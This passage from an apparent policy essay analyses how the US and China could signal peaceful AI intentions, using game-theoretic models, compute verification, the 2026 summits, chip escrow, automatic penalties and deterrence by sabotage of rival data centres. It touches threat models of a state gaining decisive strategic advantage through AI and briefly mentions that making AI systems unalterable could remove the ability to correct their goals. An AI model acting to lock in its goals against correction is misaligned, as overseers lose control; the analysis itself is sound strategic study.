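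Selling China the best American chips would erode the main American advantage in AI, which an expansionist United States would want to keep. Of the steps available now, this probably comes closest to satisfying Kydd's test, but it would also be among the most dangerous if China turned out to be expansionist. Beijing might still suspect a hidden motive, since cheap imports of good chips would make it harder for China's own chipmakers to grow.

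A country that capped the size of its training runs, or paused them, would lose time. Suppose the United States were eight months ahead and stopped frontier training for six months while China continued at the same speed. The lead would shrink to two months, and American companies would lose revenue from the models they had not built. With a cap at the size of today's largest runs, these losses would be small at first and grow each year as companies wanted to build larger models.

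An expansionist state that was ahead would not want to stop unless it could continue in secret. If it was behind, it might eagerly propose a pause that held its rival back. An observer can therefore infer different things from the same proposal depending on whether the state making it is ahead or behind.

| Step | Main cost to the state taking it | What a rival could see | Would an expansionist state take it too? |
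|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge not to attack AI projects | The option of sabotage | The words | Yes, especially if it is ahead |
| Human control of military AI | Speed in combat, if the rule is strict | The words, but not the software | Yes |
| Sovereignty in model specifications | Some spying and military uses | The published text, but not secret copies | Yes, if it keeps an unrestricted copy |
| Tighter oversight of force and covert action | Speed, secrecy and presidential power | The law and the debate over it | Less willingly |
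| Disclosure of large training runs | Commercial secrets and perhaps locations | What the state reports | Yes, for its civilian runs |
| Looser chip controls | Part of its lead in compute, though sellers gain: the H20 limits cost Nvidia about $8 billion in one quarter | Almost everything | Only for chips it can spare |
| Cap or pause on frontier training | Up to six months of lead for a six-month pause, plus lost revenue | Large data centres, but not research | Not if it is ahead, unless it can cheat |

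Most of these steps would require a state to give up time, secrecy or freedom of action, so few of them can be given a price. Spending money alone would not reassure a rival much. Patell and Guest point out that a state planning to dominate others would gain even more than a peaceful one from being left alone while it built its AI, so it would be at least as willing to spend the money. They also consider guarantees that would put something valuable at risk, such as keeping American chips in a country that could seize them, but these are far outside normal policy.

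### What counting compute can show

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so the run would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips working for a little over three months. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings and detect their heat, and a rival may be able to trace the chips and the electricity supply.

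These signs show how much computing a country could be doing, but not what the computing is for. From outside, a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a model to design medicines, training one to break into computer networks, or serving ordinary customers. To tell these uses apart, inspectors would need records from the chips or access to the software, and either could expose trade secrets.

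Patell and Guest explain that a rival would have to be sure that the AI systems it knows about can't or won't be used against it, and that there are no others. Inspectors might eventually be able to test known systems, but the tools are still at an early stage. To rule out unknown systems, they would have to keep track of a large share of the country's compute. Special hardware could one day limit what chips do, but its designers think it might need several more years of development.

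An example with invented numbers shows why the two kinds of evidence differ so much. Suppose China's trust in the United States is 0.2, both sides have agreed to a cap, and China assumes that an expansionist United States would certainly cheat. If cheating requires a huge new data centre that China has a 90 per cent chance of finding, a search that finds nothing raises China's trust to 0.71. If the United States could instead cheat by quietly developing better training methods, which China has only a 10 per cent chance of discovering, finding nothing raises its trust to just 0.22.

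Better methods would also weaken a fixed cap over time. If researchers found a way to train the same model with half the compute, a run that had needed 10²⁶ operations would fall below the cap. The two governments would have to keep lowering the cap and agree each time on how much methods had improved. A limit on compute also does nothing about existing models, which a company can copy onto an ordinary storage drive.

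Counting compute is most useful for checking a pause on the largest training runs over a year or two. It would be far less useful for checking that a military uses its existing models with restraint.

### Whose promise is it?

A government can most easily influence the companies that train frontier models by being their customer. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It could use such contracts to set conditions on how its own staff use the models, but not to control what the companies build for everyone else.

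A law could do that, and repealing it would take another vote in Congress. An executive order is quicker to issue, but Biden's reporting rule lasted less than fifteen months. Even a good law would be harder to enforce against a few researchers with a new idea than against a large data centre. China's government has more informal power over its companies and could probably stop a project faster. But outsiders would find it harder to confirm that the project had stopped, because China has no independent press or courts to expose a violation.

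Companies can also hold back on their own. Anthropic, for example, delayed the release of its Claude chatbot until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. *Decoding Intentions* describes this as a costly signal because the company gave up the chance to be first. But Anthropic was addressing its competitors and the public, and an official in Beijing had no reason to treat a start-up's product schedule as American policy.

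However, that official might not separate company from state so clearly. Patell and Guest cite 2025 research by Xiao on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If that view is common, the US government may get the blame when an American company breaks a promise but little credit when a company keeps one.

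### What the two presidents gave up in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In the talks before the September summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents but kept chip controls off the agenda, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Easing those controls would have been the biggest sacrifice for the United States and the easiest concession for China to check.

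The summit produced the alert channel, a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, but no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The White House did not define what counts as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear how much each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In mid-November the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

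Agreeing to such a channel is cheap talk, because a hostile government would also agree in order to learn about dangerous accidents abroad. Using it could be costly, because a government that reported a serious failure in one of its own models would admit a weakness and might reveal an ability its rival did not know about. Such a report could therefore be good evidence of intent. Silence would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that nothing has gone wrong or that one side is hiding a failure.

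The November understanding on military AI looks weaker on a close reading of the public accounts. AsiaOne reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, but then spoke only of "major" actions and operations. A single drone strike would probably fall under his first version but not his second. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. In it, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure it always stays under human control. Since only the American side has publicly described a military agreement, the understanding can hardly bind China. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how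 the understanding will work.

Xi also met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But Xi would have lost nothing by making this gesture even if his aims were hostile. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge. That would have done little to reassure officials in either country who were worried about the two leaders' successors.

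The most expensive American act that week was the new rule on chips in overseas data centres, which the Commerce Department announced three days before the presidents met. It closed off business for American chipmakers and for the data centres that rent out their chips. The rule was a costly signal of resolve, because it showed that the United States was willing to lose money to keep China behind. A frightened, security-seeking state might have done the same, but a Chinese analyst comparing words with actions that week would have had little reason to feel reassured.

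Osgood's scheme lets a state protect itself while it makes friendly gestures, so he would have objected to the lack of any friendly step of comparable size, not to firmness itself. Neither government made a unilateral AI concession that year that it could not easily reverse. The talks may still have been worth having. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency, and the 1963 hotline was useful for the same reason. Regular meetings can also help each side find out whether the other believes its promises, as Patell and Guest point out. But they are much better at preventing misunderstandings than at showing what either side wants.

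### How each side reads the other's proposals

China has proposed its own plans for AI, mostly through international institutions. In October 2023 Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, urging major powers to be cautious about military AI and opposing the use of technological monopolies to cut other countries off from AI supplies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai.

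China would give up little under these proposals. It would gain influence from hosting the organisation, and a ban on cutting off supplies would mainly restrict the United States. American officials have treated such ideas with suspicion. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, welcomed dialogue with China in September but said it must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. The United States has also asked the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, not to govern AI.

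American offers have a similar bias. An alert channel and an exchange of testing methods would leave the American lead intact, and they deal with the danger of a sudden leap in AI, which worries many American officials and companies. Mazarr writes that most reports on official opinion in China describe a different view, in which Chinese experts do not expect to fall disastrously behind at any single moment and think that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If so, an American promise not to abuse superintelligence addresses something Beijing is not very worried about, while the chip controls affect something it cares about now.

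The two governments use different names for what they agreed in September. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" the next day, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The name itself is unimportant, but a similar disagreement over the meaning of "human control" or "serious incident" would matter a great deal, because each side could honestly believe the other had broken its word.

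Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they have to settle tariff issues, including a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. On AI, they could make the alert channel more informative at little risk by agreeing on a list of incidents that each side must report, including accidents with its own military systems. A government with something to hide would find that list harder to accept than another statement about human control.

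## Should AI restraint start with safe, reversible steps or with revealing ones?

The United States and China could quickly abandon nearly everything they agreed about AI in 2026, including incident reporting. Such steps appeal to a nervous government because it loses little if its rival turns out to be hostile. But an expansionist state can take them just as safely, so they are poor evidence of intent. Osgood advised starting small, while Bidgood and Revill prefer costly signals that are hard to reverse. Kydd's game can show what a state gains and loses by keeping its steps reversible.

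### How an escape route changes the separating step

In Kydd's game, a state that holds back while its rival arms loses *a* in the first round. Suppose it could stop holding back partway through and lose only half as much. A six-month training pause would work this way if the state discovered after three months that its rival was still training, and each lost month did equal harm. The following calculation is not Kydd's, but it keeps his other payoffs and sets trust at 0.2.

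Take an expansionist state that pretends to be peaceful.

- If the rival is security-seeking (probability 0.2), pretending costs it *a*, because it passes up the chance to exploit the rival.
- If the rival is expansionist (probability 0.8), pretending now costs it 0.5*a*.
- The average cost is 0.2*a* + 0.4*a*, or 0.6*a*. The average reward in the second round is still 0.4.
- Pretending does not pay if 0.6*a* ≥ 0.4, which means *a* ≥ 0.67.

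A security-seeking state that takes the same step honestly faces a different sum.

- It gains *a* if the rival is security-seeking and loses 0.5*a* if the rival is expansionist.
- The average cost is 0.4*a* − 0.2*a*, or 0.2*a*, and the average reward later is again 0.4.
- The step is worth taking if 0.2*a* ≤ 0.4, which means *a* ≤ 2.

The separating window therefore moves from 0.40–0.67 to 0.67–2.00. A reversible step has to be about two thirds larger before it reveals anything, but a security-seeking state is willing to take one up to three times as large as before. If *L* is the loss from being exploited, as a multiple of *a*, the window's lower limit is 2*t*/(*t* + (1 − *t*)*L*) and its upper limit is 2*t*/((1 − *t*)*L* − *t*). There is no upper limit once (1 − *t*)*L* falls to *t* or below.

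| Loss if exploited (*L*) | Window when trust is 0.2 | Window when trust is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kydd's game) | 0.40 to 0.67 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 to 2.00 | 0.36 to 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 or more | 0.62 to 1.60 |
| 0 | 2.00 or more | 2.00 or more |

The wider window partly addresses the objection that governments have only a few steps to choose from. At a trust of 0.1, halving the loss makes the window about four times as wide, so a government is more likely to have a suitable step. But it has to make the step larger as well as safer. In Kydd's original game, a step worth 0.5 separates the two kinds of state. If a government added an escape route to that step without enlarging it, an expansionist state would copy it. A step with no risk at all would have to matter twice as much as everything after it, which is hard to imagine while the most powerful AI systems are still to be built.

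A good escape route opens only if the rival cheats. The calculation assumes that a pretender permanently loses its chance to exploit a peaceful rival in the first round. If undoing the step halved everything at stake in that round, including the pretender's missed gain, the step would be half as big, and the window would narrow from 0.67–2.00 to 0.80–1.33. A state could instead promise to pause training for six months and reserve the right to resume early if it caught its rival training, but not if it changed its mind.

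Low-stakes first steps had another drawback in a laboratory experiment by Yoder and Haynes. After both players had held back in the first round, security-seeking players were less likely to hold back again if the first-round stakes had been lower.

### Undoing the act and undoing its effects

A government can end a training pause in a day but cannot recover the months it lost. Still, a fixed-length pause may be only a small sacrifice for an expansionist state if its rival pauses too, because the state only has to wait for the pause to end. Patell and Guest describe the same weakness in a scheme where the United States would deposit money or other assets with a third party and get them back on a set date. An aggressive United States could behave well until that date and attack the next day.

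A state might also pause for reasons unrelated to its rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. If so, an expansionist state that feared losing control of its own system would pause as readily as a peaceful one. A pause would then show that the state feared the technology, which is useful to know, but would leave its other aims unclear.

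Lifting a cap on the size of training runs takes only a signature, but how soon that has any effect depends on what companies did while the cap was in force. If they kept buying chips and used them to serve customers, they could switch those chips to a larger training run fairly quickly. If they stopped building large data centres, they would have to build them first. A cap that stops construction is therefore better evidence of restraint, and the lack of building can be checked by satellite.

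Unlike a pause, publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, since nobody can recall the copies, but the advantage given away shrinks as newer models appear. A state could release last year's model and lose very little because it had kept a better one. Publishing a new training method would usually be a greater sacrifice, since a rival could use it to train its own future models. Either release would also help criminals and third countries, so a peaceful government might refuse for reasons unrelated to its rival.

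Patell and Guest's idea of keeping American chips in a country that could seize them would avoid part of this tradeoff. The United States could keep using the chips remotely, so it would lose little unless it attacked another country. The chips would need no return date, so a country only pretending to be peaceful could not wait for the arrangement to end. However, an aggressive United States might take the chips back by force, and politicians would probably agree to place too few abroad to deter an attack.

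Some irreversible steps would be dangerous even with a friendly rival. In principle, developers could build AI systems that always refused to help attack another country, and that helped to build new systems only if those would also refuse. Nobody knows how to do this reliably. Patell and Guest warn that a reliable method might remove the ability to correct an AI system's goals, which many researchers think is necessary for preventing accidents. The same method could also make bad principles permanent.

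### Why permanent concessions should come in instalments

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied two players who can raise their level of cooperation in each period but never lower it. They give disarmament as an example, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild. Each player would rather let the other do the cooperating, and can punish a cheat only by refusing to give more. Neither can therefore safely give everything at once, since it would have nothing left to withhold.

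In one example, full cooperation is 1 and each player values the next period at 80 per cent of the present one. On the best path the players can sustain, cooperation starts at 0.40, rises to 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59, and keeps rising towards 0.80 without ever reaching it. In most versions of the model, the players stop short of full cooperation however patient they are.

The increases on that path get smaller, whereas Osgood wanted steps to grow. The recommendations differ because they address different problems. Lockwood and Thomas's players already know that both are tempted to cheat, so they only need a way to keep each other from cheating. A state that does not know what its rival wants also needs steps large enough to expose a rival that is only pretending to cooperate. It could first take growing, reversible steps to learn about its rival, then make permanent concessions in instalments.

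### A ladder for AI

The sketch below adapts Osgood's scheme in this way. Either country could begin, and its rival could respond with a different step that requires a similar sacrifice.

| Rung | Step | What the state can undo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report its own serious AI accidents, including military ones | Future reports, but not what the rival has learned |
| 2 | Announce large training runs in advance and admit foreign observers to one data centre | Future visits and notices |
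| 3 | Cap training runs at the size of today's largest for six months | The cap, though not delays in building |
| 4 | Pause frontier training for six months, resuming early only if the rival is caught training | The pause, but not the lost months |
| 5 | Place chips in a third country, in batches | Later batches only |

The state moves up the ladder once it has confirmed, by its own means, that its rival has made a comparable sacrifice. If four months pass without a clear answer, it renews the present step at the same size and repeats the invitation. If it confirms that the rival has cheated, it moves down two rungs and says what would bring it back up. It would have to announce these rules at the start, so that moving down did not look like a new act of hostility.

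Osgood would have replied to cheating with just enough firmness to undo the rival's gain. Dubovik and Parakhonyak (2018) give a reason to go further. They argue in *Escalating games* that cooperation can become more fragile when there are many levels between peace and full conflict and players cannot answer small offences with large punishments. Adding enough levels to a Prisoner's Dilemma can leave full conflict as the only stable outcome, however patient the players are. With twenty closely spaced levels, a rival could cheat slightly at one after another and face only a small penalty each time. With five levels and a penalty of two levels, even minor cheating would be punished heavily, but so would an innocent mistake, such as an unreported training run at a careless company.

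The first rung could use the incident channel agreed in September, but the channel's existence should not count as a reason to move up.

### How closely to tie each step to the reply

*Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024), a formal study by Haynes and Yoder, who also tested Kydd's game in the laboratory, describes a tradeoff between getting a rival to cooperate and learning its intentions. A strict rule such as tit for tat gets more cooperation from hostile states in the short term because it gives even an expansionist rival a good reason to behave well. Cooperation is then weaker evidence of a rival's intentions. Looser reciprocity gets less cooperation but better evidence. The study illustrates the tradeoff with British foreign policy before the First World War.

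A hypothetical example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose trust is 0.2 and a security-seeking rival would take a cooperative step regardless of the reward. If strict reciprocity leads an expansionist rival to take the step 80 per cent of the time to earn the reward, the state sees cooperation 84 per cent of the time, but seeing it raises trust only to 0.24. If the expansionist rival takes the step only 30 per cent of the time under looser reciprocity, the state sees cooperation 44 per cent of the time, but seeing it raises trust to 0.45.

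The better choice depends on what the step does. Accident reports are useful whoever sends them, so a state should reward them promptly but not treat them as proof of good intentions. A pause matters more as evidence of intentions, so the state should avoid offering a reward that would tempt an insincere rival to pause.

Yoder, in *Hedging for Better Bets*, proposes another way to make cooperation more informative. In his model, a declining state reduces a rising state's incentive to fake cooperation by containing it to a limited degree, short of war. A pretender cooperates to escape opposition, so it has less reason to pretend if it will face some opposition anyway. Applied to AI, this would mean keeping certain American chip controls outside the ladder, whatever China did. Chinese restraint would then be more convincing, because it could not get those controls removed. But a peaceful China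 would face them too, and might take them as proof that the United States meant to hold it down.

Yoder also mentions the opposite approach, in which a declining state withdraws from a region and watches what the rising state does with its new freedom. An AI version might be lifting one modest chip restriction and seeing how China used the chips. That would be a more direct test, provided American analysts could tell commercial uses from military ones.

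### When progress is faster than the reply

If each rung takes four months, a state needs twenty months to complete the ladder. Leaders can announce a reply within days. Khrushchev answered Kennedy's speech in five days, and Gorbachev answered Bush in eight. Confirming that a rival has kept its word takes longer. American intelligence agencies needed ten months to report that Gorbachev's withdrawals matched his promise. Even arranging a conversation could take weeks. The White House announced the new AI dialogue in late September and said it would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported.

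Rapid progress in AI would weaken the ladder in two ways. First, Kydd measures a step against what is at stake later. Suppose a cap is worth half of those later stakes when a government announces it, and the stakes double before the next round. The cap is then worth only a quarter of them, below the 0.40 that Kydd's original game requires at a trust of 0.2. Each new step would have to be twice as large as the last to keep the same relative size. Second, three months of secret training would do more harm if AI were improving quickly. A state that discovered the cheating could still end its pause, but it might already have suffered nearly the full loss, so leaving early would save it little.

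Haynes (2019), in *A Question of Costliness*, shows that signals can also be more credible when leaders have shorter time horizons, because a state that cares less about the future is less willing to make the sacrifices a long deception requires. His example is Kaiser Wilhelm II, who decided in 1890 to challenge British naval power but kept on good terms with Britain until 1897. By then the rise of the Social Democrats at home had created pressure for quick successes abroad, and he began to pursue colonies and a large fleet openly. He no longer felt able to wait, although waiting would have let him exploit a Britain weakened by the Boer War.

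Haynes finds that under other conditions, short horizons encourage states to hedge, which makes it harder for a peaceful state to prove itself. Kydd's game can produce a similar pair of effects. If a government valued the second round only half as much, both limits of the original window at a trust of 0.2 would halve, to 0.20 and 0.33. A step worth 0.3 would now reveal peaceful aims, but one worth 0.5 would be too risky for a peaceful government to take. The rival therefore has to judge the government's patience as well as its aims. Haynes finds that uncertainty about both can, surprisingly, allow cooperation under a wider range of conditions.

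A fast AI race does not make restraint more credible by shortening everybody's time horizon. Impatience makes a leader care less about a distant prize, but rapid progress brings the prize closer. An expansionist government that expected decisive AI within a year would have to hide its aims for only a year, which even an impatient leader might manage.

A government that expects such rapid progress would therefore do better to open with a cap or a pause that requires a sacrifice from the first day, and that it can end if its rival cheats, than to spend its first eight months on accident reports and visits. But the option to end the restraint early is of little use if the government can't detect cheating in time. Accident reports and visits help build that ability, so it should start them alongside the cap or pause, without waiting for them to build trust first.

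## Can restraint today show what a state will do with much stronger AI?

A training cap or pause can show what a government wants while its rivals are still strong enough to hurt it. Those rivals may worry more about what it would do later, if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest give two reasons why restraint now is poor evidence of restraint later. The first, the *power shift problem*, is that the gain from breaking a promise may come to exceed anything the state gave up to make the promise believable. The second, the *type shift problem*, is that the state's leaders or their aims may change before that advantage is within reach.

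### How a growing prize closes the window

Kydd's game can represent the power shift, although Kydd did not use it that way. In his version, an expansionist state gets a payoff of 2 for exploiting a trusting rival in the second round. Suppose stronger AI raises this payoff to *G* and changes nothing else.

- Pretending to be peaceful in the first round still costs the expansionist state *a*.
- The rival is security-seeking with probability *t*, so the average reward for pretending is now *Gt*.
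- Pretending does not pay if *a* ≥ *Gt*.
- A security-seeking state does not want the bigger prize, so it will still accept any step up to 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

A separating step therefore exists only if *Gt* is no larger than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), which means *G* ≤ 2/(1 − 2*t*).

| Trust (*t*) | Largest step a peaceful state will take | Largest prize (*G*) at which a separating step exists |
|---|---|---|
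| 0.4 | 4.00 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.50 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.2 |

At a trust of 0.2, once the prize for cheating has grown by two thirds, from 2 to 3.3, any step large enough to expose a pretender is too dangerous for a peaceful state to take. At a trust of 0.1, the same happens once the prize has grown by a quarter. Kydd's claim that security-seeking states can reassure each other however little trust they start with holds only while the prize for cheating stays close to the value of peace.

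The option to end a step early helps a little. If it halved a state's loss from being exploited, the largest tolerable prize at a trust of 0.2 would rise from 3.3 to 6. But the step itself would then have to be worth 2.0, twice the normal stakes of the second round.

Peace may also become more valuable. If AI brought new medicines and faster growth that peaceful states could share, those states would take larger risks to secure peace, and the upper limit would rise. At a trust of 0.2, a separating step exists as long as domination is worth no more to an expansionist state than 1.67 times what mutual restraint is worth to a security-seeking one.

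Domination may also be worth less than it seems. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), Delaney points out that a state with a decisive advantage would almost certainly win a confrontation but might still suffer serious harm. Fighting China could draw American resources away from rapid growth, end profitable trade and leave some surviving missiles aimed at American cities. A state would need what Delaney calls an *overwhelming* strategic advantage to win with negligible harm to itself.

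### Costs that a pretender would gladly pay

Patell and Guest reach a bleaker result with a different game. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and its rival must decide whether to attack before that happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side would lose 3 in a war, and that domination would be worth 10 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one.

If burning money could prevent a Chinese attack, a restrained American government would burn up to 3 units. An aggressive one would burn up to 13, because it would avoid the war and also win the prize. Any sum that would deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one. So neither sunk costs nor installment costs can show that a state is restrained, since it pays them whatever it later does with its advantage.

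Kydd's result is more encouraging because in his game an expansionist state loses more by holding back than a peaceful state does, whereas both lose the same amount by burning money.

Tied hands and reducible costs are more promising because the state loses something only if it breaks its word. If the penalty for dominating China were at least 10, even an aggressive US government would gain nothing by doing so. China would not need to know which kind of government it faced, because both kinds would behave the same way. Like a self-binding commitment, this would reassure China by changing what the United States would do, not by revealing what it wants.

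In one special case, tied hands would also reveal intentions. An aggressive government might fear that its rival would catch up, and might prefer an early war to losing its unused advantage. It would then refuse a penalty of 13 or more, which a restrained government would readily accept.

But somebody has to be able to impose the penalty. Other governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, and a state that could impose its will on them would no longer need their cooperation. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before gaining such power that would bind it afterwards. Patell and Guest are slightly more optimistic. They think an all-powerful United States would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of outgrowing its rivals, though probably not enough to make a promise believable by itself.

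### When leaders or their aims change

In Patell and Guest's game, the rival refrains from attacking only if the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive is no higher than the harm from a war divided by the harm from being dominated. If domination would be 20 times as bad for China as a war, China could tolerate at most a 5 per cent chance. In Kydd's ordinary game, a state can tolerate up to a 50 per cent chance that its rival has changed.

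Five per cent is a demanding standard for a country that holds a presidential election every four years. A leader who stays in office might also change. No official has held the power a decisive advantage would bring, so a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how an official would use it. Patell and Guest suggest appointing people who have shown respect for other countries' sovereignty, but accept that the same doubt applies to those appointees. Regular diplomacy would give the rival fresh evidence of the current leaders' aims, but only until their state gained the advantage.

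A change in a state's aims undermines a signal of its intentions more than it undermines a commitment backed by a penalty. A penalty large enough to deter an aggressive government would also deter a peaceful one that later became aggressive, unless its new leaders wanted domination more than anyone had expected. This is a good reason to look for penalties that would still work after a shift in power, even if they seem strange.

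### Deposits, locks and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest examine several such devices. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of them today, and they do not claim that it should.

Keeping American chips in a country that could seize them is a form of *escrow*, in which a third party keeps a deposit if its owner breaks a promise. It is difficult to make the deposit large enough, because it has to be worth as much as domination. If AI multiplied the size of the American economy, a sum that is enormous now might become trivial. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that grows with the economy, or one made of things AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. But a government prepared to dominate the world would be very unlikely to hold back to save a museum collection. Chips would hold their value better because the American advantage would depend on them,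 but only if a large share of the country's chips were abroad.

The country holding the chips could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack on China. An aggressive United States would then have to strike both countries at once to retake the chips. Even a temporary deposit could be useful if the chips were returned several years after American AI reached an agreed level, because China would have those years to negotiate or catch up.

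AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a more sweeping plan, in which states would deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public so that dozens of companies could catch up. Each side could then threaten to destroy the other's compute, and public research would make it harder for anyone to gain a large lead.

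*Active shields*, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Nuclear weapons already carry locks that stop a rogue officer from using them, but these locks don't stop the government that owns the weapons. An active shield would have to detect on its own whether its country was under attack. Its owner would have reason to fake an attack, and an enemy would have reason to hide a real one. A simpler lock, such as one that disabled a missile when it entered Chinese airspace, would be harder to fool because it would only need to detect the missile's location. But the missile could not then be used to retaliate against China, so no nuclear power would fit that lock to its main deterrent.

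A state could also set up an automatic penalty, such as a switch that would cut the power to its military data centres if sensors detected that it had struck first. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If any participant complained, United Nations sanctions would return after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept the result. A switch would not need anybody's consent. However, if officials could override it, an aggressive government would do so, and if they could not, an enemy might shut down the country's defences by faking the signal.

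The remaining idea is to build AI systems that lack the ability to help dominate another country. This is difficult because dangerous skills tend to emerge as AI becomes more capable in general. Even a system that reliably refused to design weapons could help with ordinary research, and its owners could later turn the discoveries into weapons themselves. Preventing that would mean giving up a good deal of useful science.

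With all these devices, the rival would also have to be sure that the state was not building other weapons or AI systems outside the arrangement. Chips held abroad come closest to practical, because the holder could count them and would not have to inspect software. But they would restrain only a government that valued those chips more than whatever it hoped to win.

### Sabotage instead of trust

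Under mutual assured AI malfunction, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan for deterrence by sabotage, a state avoids both problems by acting before power can shift, whatever its rival intends. It might begin with cyberattacks on training runs, then physically attack data centres if those failed. Hendrycks and Khoja explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the plan assumes no superpower would stand by while another turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists clear rules for escalation, openness about AI infrastructure and data centres far from cities as ways to keep such a standoff stable.

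Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja treat mistrust as fixed and do not consider whether a state could build trust deliberately. However, a state that could build only a little trust might still need a fallback.

The more serious difficulty, which Mazarr also raises, is knowing when to strike. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford contrasts the plan with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line. AI has no such line, and a state could exploit that by enlarging its training runs a little at a time. Delaney replies that vague threats can also deter. Russian pilots do not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but they would probably be bolder if they knew that none would.

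AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a government could overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips and order sabotage, when China was only expanding its cloud computing services. Or they might watch the data centres closely and miss a better training method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American counterparts. If progress were rapid, each government might also strike first because it feared the other was about to.

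A government that relies on sabotage therefore doesn't need to judge a rival's intentions, but it has a greater need to judge the rival's progress. If it could do so reliably, it could also police a training pause. Mazarr adds that the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because nuclear deterrence kept the peace by leaving neither side able to strike first and escape retaliation, while this plan requires both sides to be ready to strike first.

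Delaney breaks the prediction into three parts. China would have to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely), then attack American projects seriously enough to delay them by six months (60 per cent), and the United States would have to back down (60 per cent). The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that a plan can be plausible at every step and still probably fail.

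The United States could reassure China by leaving its AI projects easy to sabotage, for instance by building data centres in remote places and not pursuing the strictest cybersecurity. China would then have a means of stopping an American bid for dominance. An expansionist government would be reluctant to accept this vulnerability, so accepting it would be good evidence of peaceful intent. It would also invite theft, as well as attacks during unrelated disputes. Karl Mueller, writing with Kreps and colleagues, notes that a state cannot make its AI industry as safe as possible and also vulnerable enough to reassure a rival, and that private companies own most of the American AI industry.

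### If nuclear deterrence survives

James Fearon, in the same collection, doubts that the prize exists, at least against a country with nuclear weapons. North Korea has less than half South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Transforming the American economy with AI would not change that, because wealth does not protect cities from a nuclear strike.

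An attacker could escape retaliation only by finding and destroying submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and the defender could add decoys cheaply. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a desperate state could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of enemy leaders, but he considers such powers fanciful.

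If he is right, nuclear weapons already provide the penalty that escrow and automatic switches are meant to create. The United States could not dominate China without risking its own cities, even if its leaders or their aims changed. China would then need much less evidence from American restraint, because its survival would not depend on American goodwill.

This protection does nothing for countries without nuclear weapons, and Fearon expects AI to help armies seize territory that a nuclear power would not risk its cities to defend. An AI that slightly improved the chances of a successful first strike could also make both sides more nervous in a crisis, even if neither would attack in calmer times.

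### How doubt lowers the standard

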